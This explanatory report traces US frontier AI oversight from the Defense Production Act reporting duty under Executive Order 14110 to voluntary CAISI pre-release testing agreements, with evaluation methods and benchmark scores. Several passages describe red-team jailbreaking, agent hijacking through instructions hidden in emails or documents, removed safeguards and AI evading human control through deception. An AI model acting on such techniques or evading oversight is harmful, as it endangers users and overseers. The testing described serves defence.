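# From mandatory AI reporting to voluntary government testing in the United States

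## What did developers have to report before January 2025?

In 2023 and 2024 the United States government required companies training the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report on that work. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order behind the requirement on 20 January 2025, and federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary evaluations and partnerships with companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June 2026 Trump signed a new order under which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced hacking ability. The administration reportedly settled the terms in August 2026 without publishing them. The Center for American Progress, in *The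 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the arrangement voluntary in name only.

The earlier duty concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A developer produces such a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months while software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so stealing them is in effect stealing the model. Developers also carry out red-team testing, in which they deliberately try to make a model do harm or fail, to find out what it can do. A red team might ask the model for help with a pathogen, or test whether it can break into a piece of software.

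A reporting duty needs a test for who has to report. Computing power is a practical one because a company can estimate it before training, from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, whereas nobody can measure the dangerous abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Larger runs have also tended to produce more capable models, and they cost so much that a high threshold leaves out small firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the reporting duty and also administers export controls, wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that small entities do not typically have access to computing on this scale. But computing power is an imperfect measure of ability, because a developer with better methods can get the same ability from a smaller run that falls below the threshold.

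### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model that met these criteria was still covered if it had safeguards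 against misuse.

These companies owed the government information on three subjects, "on an ongoing basis".

The first requirement concerned training. Companies had to report any ongoing or planned activity to train, develop or produce such a model, along with the physical and digital protections meant to protect the integrity of the training process against sophisticated threats. Because companies had to report their plans, the government could learn of a model before anyone had built it. Protecting the integrity of training is different from preventing theft, because an intruder who can alter the training data or code might change how the finished model behaves.

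Companies also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital measures protected them. The owner and possessor could be different parties if the developer rented its computers.

Finally, companies had to report red-team results and any steps they had taken to improve them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, was to write guidance for this testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run in four areas: lowering the barrier to biological weapons, discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Under that interim wording, a company that had never tested for self-replication had no result to report. Section 4.2(a) also did not set a standard that models had to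 pass or let Commerce delay a training run or release. The Center for AI Policy, which supported the later rule, conceded in its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements* that reporting does not guarantee responsible conduct.

Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster also had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. This requirement included cloud providers that rented out machines but trained no models of their own.

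Section 4.2 also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. These rules were a separate project under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The thresholds and the arithmetic

The order left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and clusters counted, and to update the definition regularly. Interim thresholds applied in the meantime. BIS proposed to change some of them in September 2024:

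| | Interim thresholds in the order (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second; machines in a single datacenter; networking over 100 Gbit/s | Theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second; no single-datacenter condition; networking over 300 Gbit/s |

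10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a model specialised in DNA or protein sequences could be dangerous at a much smaller size. This threshold did not quite fit the order's definition, which called for broad training data and tens of billions of parameters. A specialised biology model might have neither, yet the interim threshold applied to "any model" above it.

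Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. Their combined theoretical maximum is 10^20 operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of the maximum, or 4 × 10^19. Then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

The company would cross the general threshold in the fifth week. If it trained on biological sequences instead, it would cross the lower threshold in about 42 minutes. With 20,000 of the same chips, it would take about 145 days to cross the general threshold. It would then have to report the model but not the cluster, whose capacity of 2 × 10^19 operations per second would be a fifth of the threshold for clusters.

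Whether a cluster had to be reported also depended on how many bits (binary digits) were used to store each number when counting its operations. The order didn't specify this, referring only to "integer or floating-point operations". AI chips typically do about twice as many operations per second when the number of bits is halved. If the 10^15 in the example refers to 16-bit numbers, a cluster of 60,000 chips would be below the threshold at 16 bits (6 × 10^19) but above it at 8 bits (1.2 × 10^20). The training threshold is less sensitive to this because it counts the operations a run performs, not the speed a chip could reach.

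In its Federal Register proposal, BIS clarified some rules for counting computing operations. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and a cluster's speed would be measured without "sparsity", a technique that lets chips skip zeros and allows manufacturers to quote higher figures. BIS did not specify how to treat numerical precision. SIIA (2024), the software industry's trade association, complained that developers had several ways of measuring training compute, and asked BIS to adopt the principles agreed by members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of leading developers.

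### How the Defense Production Act compels an answer

An executive order binds federal agencies, so Biden needed a statute to bind companies. His order relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Section 705 of the act lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as necessary or appropriate to administer or enforce the act. The president can require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Before Biden's order, presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

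Before the government uses this power, a competent authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must confirm that no federal or other responsible agency already holds adequate data.

If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Wilful failure to provide required information is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company able to afford a run of 10^26 operations. The court order and the prison term are stronger deterrents, and an executive who wilfully withheld a report would risk a personal conviction.

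The same section protects the information companies submit. If the president deems it confidential, or the company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who wilfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company officer who wilfully refuses to answer. The reporting duty therefore gave individual answers to the government but not to the public.

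### What the government received in 2024

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report information, "especially AI safety test results", and that companies also had to report large computing clusters. BIS later called the January exercise a pilot survey in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Bullock (2024) described it as a one-off in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation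 to Date*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, although the White House announcement can give the impression that a permanent system was already in place.

The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), published on 30 October, reported that companies had notified Commerce of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large computing clusters they possessed. This is the fullest official account of what companies submitted, but it names no company and gives no counts or findings. It also doesn't mention model weights or their protection. Companies may well have reported on that subject too, because BIS described the survey as collecting information responsive to section 4.2(a), which included the weights.

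Complaints about the survey suggest that it covered companies' decision-making as well as their hardware and test scores. SIIA asked BIS to revise the benchmarks on which it collected general performance scores, refine its questions on tests for dangerous capabilities, and let companies explain themselves at greater length. SIIA also objected to the emphasis on whether a company would "pause" development or deployment, and preferred questions about whether the right safeguards were in place. It wanted the questions to reflect that outside evaluators seldom decide whether a model is fit for release.

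The number of models above the training threshold at the time is uncertain. In September 2024, BIS estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the training threshold. If so, most of the red-team results that Commerce received probably concerned models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, while the reports on plans and clusters concerned larger future runs.

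### What BIS planned to collect

BIS published its proposal for a standing system of quarterly reports in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. It never brought a final rule into force, so no company filed a report under the proposed system.

Each quarter, any American person or company that was carrying out or planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a cluster above the new threshold, would have had to notify BIS by email. The notice would cover plans for the following six months, so one due on 15 April would list everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, with extensions available. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep confirming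 this for seven quarters.

The emails required little from developers compared with BIS's questions. The questions had to cover the subjects in section 4.2(a), but BIS reserved the right to ask about other matters of safety, reliability or national security. Bullock called this an "extremely broad and flexible" power to gather information. The definition of training was also broad, covering every process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning after the main training run.

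BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Both SIIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), divided that by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, and both called the figure too low. The Chamber mistakenly read 333 hours as the most BIS expected of any respondent. With five companies instead of 15, the same total comes to 1,000 hours each. But the Chamber was right that a full answer would require input from the people who run the computers, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, and from the lawyers who advise them. The Chamber wanted annual reports, and SIIA would have accepted two a year. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but that concern is less convincing at these thresholds because BIS described all the companies it had in view as well-resourced technology firms.

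The stronger complaint was about security. BIS proposed that developers email it notices about some of the industry's most valuable secrets. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email gives little protection once an attacker has access to the inbox. It asked for an isolated system with strict access controls. Both trade bodies also wanted assurance that the reports could not be obtained through freedom-of-information requests, even though BIS had promised to treat every submission as confidential under section 705.

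Other commenters disagreed about the rule's scope. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) warned that the rule could put open-source developers at a disadvantage and asked for adjusted reporting for their models. In *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Chaudhry (2024) argued that the rule required too little. Chaudhry proposed wider reporting on red-team results and safety practices, a confidential channel for employees, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware.

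The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, objected to the whole proposal on legal grounds. It called for withdrawal, arguing that the DPA is an emergency statute and AI is not an emergency. In the proposal, BIS had justified the reporting almost entirely by military need. It argued that arms makers would build these models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they worked reliably, how well their makers protected them, and what an adversary might do with them. Bullock thought the law supported BIS. Congress has expanded the act's definition of national defense to include homeland security and critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. But the skeptics had a point.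 An open-ended duty to report, with questions that could change each quarter, was new. The government had historically used section 705 mainly for single studies of an industry, including one of AI in 1994.

The companies best placed to sue showed little interest in doing so. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year, with more time to respond and better handling of sensitive data. OpenAI wanted BIS to request only standardised information relevant to national security and to limit how it used the answers. Neither company opposed mandatory reporting itself. Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended rule soon, unless the next administration changed course.

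## How was the reporting duty ended, and what legal power was left?

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda, including Executive Order 14110. The new order included no reason specific to AI. From that day, the Commerce Department no longer had a presidential instruction to collect reports on training runs, model weights, red-team results or computing clusters.

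Three days after the revocation, Trump issued Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, to settle what would happen to the actions agencies had already taken under Biden's order. It directed the president's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review all of these actions, including policies and regulations, and identify any that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance". Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, as far as the law allowed. Where this took time, they were to grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. The order also required an AI action plan within 180 days.

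### The survey and the proposed rule

The reviewers had two BIS actions to consider, the survey BIS sent in January 2024 and the rule it proposed that September.

The survey was conducted only once, and companies had answered it months before the change of government, so there was little to undo. The information the government had already collected remained legally protected, because the confidentiality clause is in section 705 of the DPA and did not depend on Biden's order.

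It is unclear whether BIS published a notice withdrawing the proposed rule or just stopped work on it. The difference is fairly minor, because a proposed rule binds nobody and a later administration could propose the same rule again even after a withdrawal. An abandoned proposal would also be a poor basis for a final rule after two years. BIS wrote it to carry out an order that is no longer in force, and chose its thresholds for the models of 2024. A new administration would probably start afresh, and the DPA generally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a new regulation. A one-off survey is quicker because BIS can send it without first making a rule, as it did in 2024.

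### The administration's reasons

Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. When Trump signed Order 14179, the White House similarly described the old requirements as unnecessarily burdensome for companies and a threat to American technological leadership. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

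This is a weak description of the reporting duty. The duty did not stop any training run or block any release. Even if the paperwork had taken several times the hours BIS estimated, it would have cost little compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had to report, had not opposed the duty.

The administration's better argument was that reporting might lead to regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 credits Trump with rescinding an order that "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The concern had some basis, because BIS could have chosen its questions quite freely, and a government that collects answers about safety every quarter is better placed to start restricting what companies do. But this is a reason to limit the questions, as OpenAI had proposed, at least as much as a reason to ask none.

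### Why the statute survived

Biden's order told Commerce to collect the information, relying on a power Congress had already given the president to make companies supply it. Trump could cancel that instruction on his own, but not the power, which comes from a statute that only Congress can repeal.

The chain of authority below the president also survived, because it predated Biden's order. BIS has standing regulations for industry surveys, and the 2024 proposal would have added AI reporting to them. Revoking Order 14110 removed the reason for the addition but left the regulations in place. In principle, BIS could survey AI developers again without a new executive order, although it is hard to imagine an agency doing so against the president's stated policy.

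BIS could now find it slightly harder to meet the condition that no other agency already holds adequate data. A company that had given model access or test results to another part of Commerce could argue that BIS should get the information from that office. This argument would not help the company much if BIS asked about training plans or the protection of model weights, unless the company had shared that information too.

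Section 705 lets the president use the power "in his discretion", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This wording supports a president who wants to ask for information, but does not oblige any president to do so. No court has settled the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's objection that the DPA is only for emergencies, because BIS never issued a final rule for a court to review.

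### Is the information power in force?

It is, as of 5 December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again.

Most of the DPA has always been temporary. Congress has renewed its provisions at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service, sometimes for five years and sometimes for much less. When Trump took office, the temporary provisions were due to expire on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the provisions exempt from expiry as sections 4514, 4557, 4558 and 4565 of the U.S. Code. The information power, which is section 705 of the act and section 4555 of the code, is not exempt, so it lapses with the rest.

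Congress missed the 2025 deadline, and the DPA's temporary powers lapsed from October until November. The Congressional Research Service identifies only one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991. During the 2025 lapse, the government would have had difficulty defending any new demand for information under section 705. No AI reporting depended on section 705 by then, but if a quarterly system like the one BIS had proposed had been in place, the lapse might have interrupted it in its first year.

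Three short extensions have followed:

| Law | Old expiry date | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 (November 2025) | 30 September 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 (December 2025) | 30 January 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (September 2026) | 30 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The second extension appears in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress made the third in a stopgap spending bill, where Section 2004 changes the DPA's expiry date. That section was already in the draft of 2 August, published as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and it was also in the text before the House on 1 September (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed the bill that day by 370 votes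 to 48, and it became law on 2 September, according to *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith, 2026). Accounts of the DPA written earlier in the summer therefore give an outdated expiry date of 30 September 2026.

A longer renewal is before Congress. The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the temporary provisions to 30 September 2031, and the House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to none in April. By mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Several of its provisions would affect any future reporting duty for AI:

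- The maximum fine for refusing to supply information would rise from $10,000 to $100,000, which is still trivial for a frontier developer.
- The maximum fine for unlawfully disclosing a company's information would rise by the same amount.
- The president could not use the power to obtain sensitive personal information. That would hardly affect questions about chips and model weights.
- A new subcommittee on emerging technology, made up of officials, would study how such technology affects the national defense. AI is the first field on the list it would have to consider.

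The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency before the president could use the DPA's power to put government orders first. The Congressional Research Service describes no such condition on the information power in section 705. If Congress passed the bill in this form, the government would have a stronger answer to the claim that section 705 is only for emergencies, because Congress would have required an emergency for one power but not the other.

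The administration still uses the DPA for other purposes. In October 2026 it announced $42 million in DPA money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, and it had earlier set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These projects use the act's spending powers, which are separate from section 705. BIS also continues to survey industry. In November 2026 it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to industrial 3D printing in the defense industry. The news site Newsroom America files the announcement under the DPA, though its summary does not mention whether companies must answer. BIS, which once questioned AI developers, thus still has the legal power and staff to run surveys. AI reporting ended because the president chose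 to end it, and a president could require it again as long as Congress keeps renewing the act.

### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

After the compulsory reports ended, the government's main channel to AI developers was a small centre inside NIST that tested models with the developers' consent. The Biden administration's Commerce Department had set it up in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the department renamed it CAISSI in 2026.

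MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. This was an odd charge against the institute itself, because NIST does not regulate companies and developers had agreed to let the institute test their models. The compulsory part of the Biden system was the BIS reporting duty, which Trump had ended more than four months earlier.

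The new mission mattered more than the new name. Commerce made CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security. These evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". CAISI would also help industry write voluntary standards, assess foreign AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and resist what Commerce considers burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

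Much of this overlaps with Biden's order, since biological weapons and hacking were central to both. But the order's interim testing list also included self-replication, and its definition of a dangerous model covered evading human control through deception. CAISI's examples include neither, though the words "such as" allow for others. The Congressional Research Service sees this as part of a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes whether a model follows human values, to AI security.

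The word "demonstrable" also affects when the government learns about risks, because testers can demonstrate a risk only in a model that already exists. CAISI's list of tasks includes no equivalent of the old duty to report planned training.

CAISI is to work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including BIS, according to the full list of its tasks published by SSTI, a non-profit group that follows science and technology policy. BIS could require answers from the developers that CAISI asks for access, but none of the listed tasks involves using that power to support CAISI's requests.

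### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, the plan required by Order 14179. It recommends more than 90 actions for federal agencies. The plan does not legally bind companies, and agencies need some other authority to carry it out.

One part of the plan concerns the national security risks of frontier models. The reasoning is that American models are the most advanced, so any dangers they present are a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The main recommendation is for CAISI to "evaluate" frontier systems for these risks "in partnership with" their developers, drawing on agencies that understand cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Other recommendations are to "build, maintain, and update" national security tests, recruit leading AI researchers into government, and assess foreign systems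 for vulnerabilities and hostile influence. NIST similarly describes CAISI's task under the plan as collaborating with leading American developers.

The plan does not recommend that developers tell the government about their training runs. It includes no computing threshold, notice of planned training, register of clusters or report on who holds a model's weights. It encourages companies to work with the government on protecting their models from theft and to share information about AI vulnerabilities, but a company could do both without revealing what it is training.

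The administration recommended binding requirements elsewhere in the same document. The plan would require research institutions that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it calls for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It would also require federally funded researchers to disclose some of the datasets their AI models use. The government can impose both requirements as conditions of its funding. It has less of that leverage over developers that pay for training privately, and section 705 would have been useful for them.

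## What do the testing agreements with the Commerce Department give the government?

The partnerships on which the AI Action Plan relies began under Biden. On 29 August 2024, while the reporting duty was still in force, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on measuring dangerous abilities and reducing the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

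A memorandum of understanding usually records what the parties intend to do, without creating obligations that a court would enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described these two memoranda as not legally binding. That was acceptable to Commerce in 2024 because BIS could separately demand answers from the same companies.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, so they broadly resemble the 2024 agreements. NIST also said that the older partnerships had new terms to reflect Lutnick's directions to CAISI and the AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a Commerce spokesperson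 described the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships as "ongoing" and confirmed that both companies had updated memoranda.

Neither NIST nor the spokesperson explained what had changed, but the wording of the two announcements may be a clue. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research and ways to reduce risks, while in 2026 it wrote about national security and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". The government seems to want the tests partly for its own information, not only to help developers make safer products.

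In late June, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its most capable models, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), published the day after the announcement, had wrongly counted every major American frontier developer as a participant. The administration had been pressing Meta by email, and Meta expected to sign soon, but neither Meta nor NIST seems to have announced an agreement since. NIST has named only five companies, so smaller American developers are also outside the arrangement unless they have signed without an announcement. NIST has named no Chinese developer either, though CAISI tests Chinese models.

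### What is known of the terms

Neither the government nor any of the five companies appears to have published the text of an agreement. The fullest official description is a few lines in slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisory committee in March, less than six weeks before the new agreements. The slides list what CAISI gets from a memorandum:

- "privileged access" to models before and after deployment
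- confidential sharing of evaluation results, so that developers can improve their safeguards and CAISI can improve its tests
- a waiver of the developer's terms of service, so that testers can jailbreak the model and look for security problems

Jailbreaking a model means tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. Developers' terms normally forbid this, and a developer may close the account of a customer who keeps trying. CAISI's testers need the waiver because they have to attempt jailbreaks as part of their work.

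The slides also list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA" (GSA is the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency). This could mean three memoranda with developers, plus one each with the British institute and the purchasing agency. If so, a third company had signed before May without any announcement. But the three may count something else, so an outsider can't be sure how many developers had agreements in March 2026.

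More importantly, NIST has not disclosed how long before release a developer should provide a model, what makes a new model "major" enough to count, whether CAISI may publish a result over the developer's objection, or how much notice either side must give before leaving the agreement. The June 2026 executive order, which set up a separate arrangement, does specify early access of up to 30 days.

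### How an evaluation works

CAISI begins evaluating an unreleased American model when the developer gives it access. The developer does not have to hand over the weights. CAISI tested the OpenAI and Anthropic models in its published reports by sending them questions and tasks through a cloud service and recording their responses.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want these because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and a criminal could use a jailbreak to get it.

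Models have two layers of safeguards that can be removed for testing. System-level safeguards are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions or answers. Model-level safeguards are the tendency to refuse that a developer trains into the weights. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards off, but they tested no version without the model-level safeguards. The models' hacking scores may therefore understate what a thief could do with stolen weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals. NIST's phrase "reduced or removed" suggests that some developers have also weakened or removed the model-level safeguards for unpublished evaluations, but NIST gives no examples.

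CAISI still concentrates on hacking, biology and chemistry, according to its current NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI". The centre also tests general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. It also tests whether an attacker can hijack agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads.

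Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark becomes less useful once its tasks are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or accidentally. CAISI writes some of its own benchmarks and keeps them private. It gets access to others under separate research agreements with outside groups, including the AI evaluator METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

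For subjects that need knowledge NIST does not have, CAISI relies on the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of federal agencies that it chairs. The founding members in November 2024 included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, participants came from more than 10 agencies. The taskforce's subjects are broader than CAISI's usual three and include nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Its members jointly develop tests and run red-team exercises.

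CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Tests related to nuclear weapons presumably require this, because the questions, the correct answers or both may be secret. It is not public how a company's unreleased model gets into a classified facility or who controls it there.

After the tests, CAISI shares the results with the developer in confidence, and evaluators from other agencies give feedback through TRAINS. Two companies have described flaws they learned about this way. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said its work with NIST gave it insights into two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its systems, which could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer an agent was using. OpenAI's engineers thought the flaws were useless to an attacker until researchers combined them with a known hijacking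 technique. SecureWorld reported that Anthropic's work with CAISI revealed ways around its models' safety mechanisms, which the company then fixed. In both cases, outside testers found what the company's own staff had missed or dismissed, which is a good reason for a developer to take part even if no law requires it.

The developer receives the findings, but one of the taskforce's stated goals is to distribute them to national security agencies as well, "for use in their mission space". NIST does not elaborate. Early knowledge of a model's hacking ability would help the NSA both protect government networks and spy on foreign ones.

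### What CAISI has measured

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST gave no breakdown, so it is unclear how many took place before release or whether the total includes tests of Chinese models. Several of the evaluations could also have been of the same model.

CAISI has published only a handful of its evaluations. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes two tests that the American and British institutes ran jointly before deployment, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024. More recent figures for American models come mostly from CAISI's reports on Chinese models, which include American ones for comparison.

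One such report covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI (2026) ran it on rented chips in April 2026 and needed no agreement with DeepSeek, because the company has published the model's weights. The testers first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science benchmark to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then ran nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI had committed to these benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the model did badly.

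To combine the scores, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task has an even chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than two months earlier, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve it about 93% of the time.

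CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the gap looked closer to two months. The eight-month figure is an average, and the gap varied widely between subjects. On one set of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 scored 32%, which CAISI estimated from part of the set. DeepSeek V4 was also cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged on both cost and performance.

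The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has more on hacking. It also includes Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that reportedly led the White House to consider mandatory review before release. These are some of the scores, with system-level safeguards off for the American models:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
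| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 48.4% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 60.7% | 78.0% |

In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and the score is the share of possible milestones that the model reaches. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of security puzzles, and PortBench requires the model to rewrite a program in another language. Mythos Preview scored far higher than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, so one of these tests alone would give a wrong idea of how the two models compare.

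CAISI also tested the models' safeguards, this time using the public versions of the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused during 10 ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build an attack step by step but contained no overtly malicious requests. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Even good refusals would offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because users who run the model themselves can remove them.

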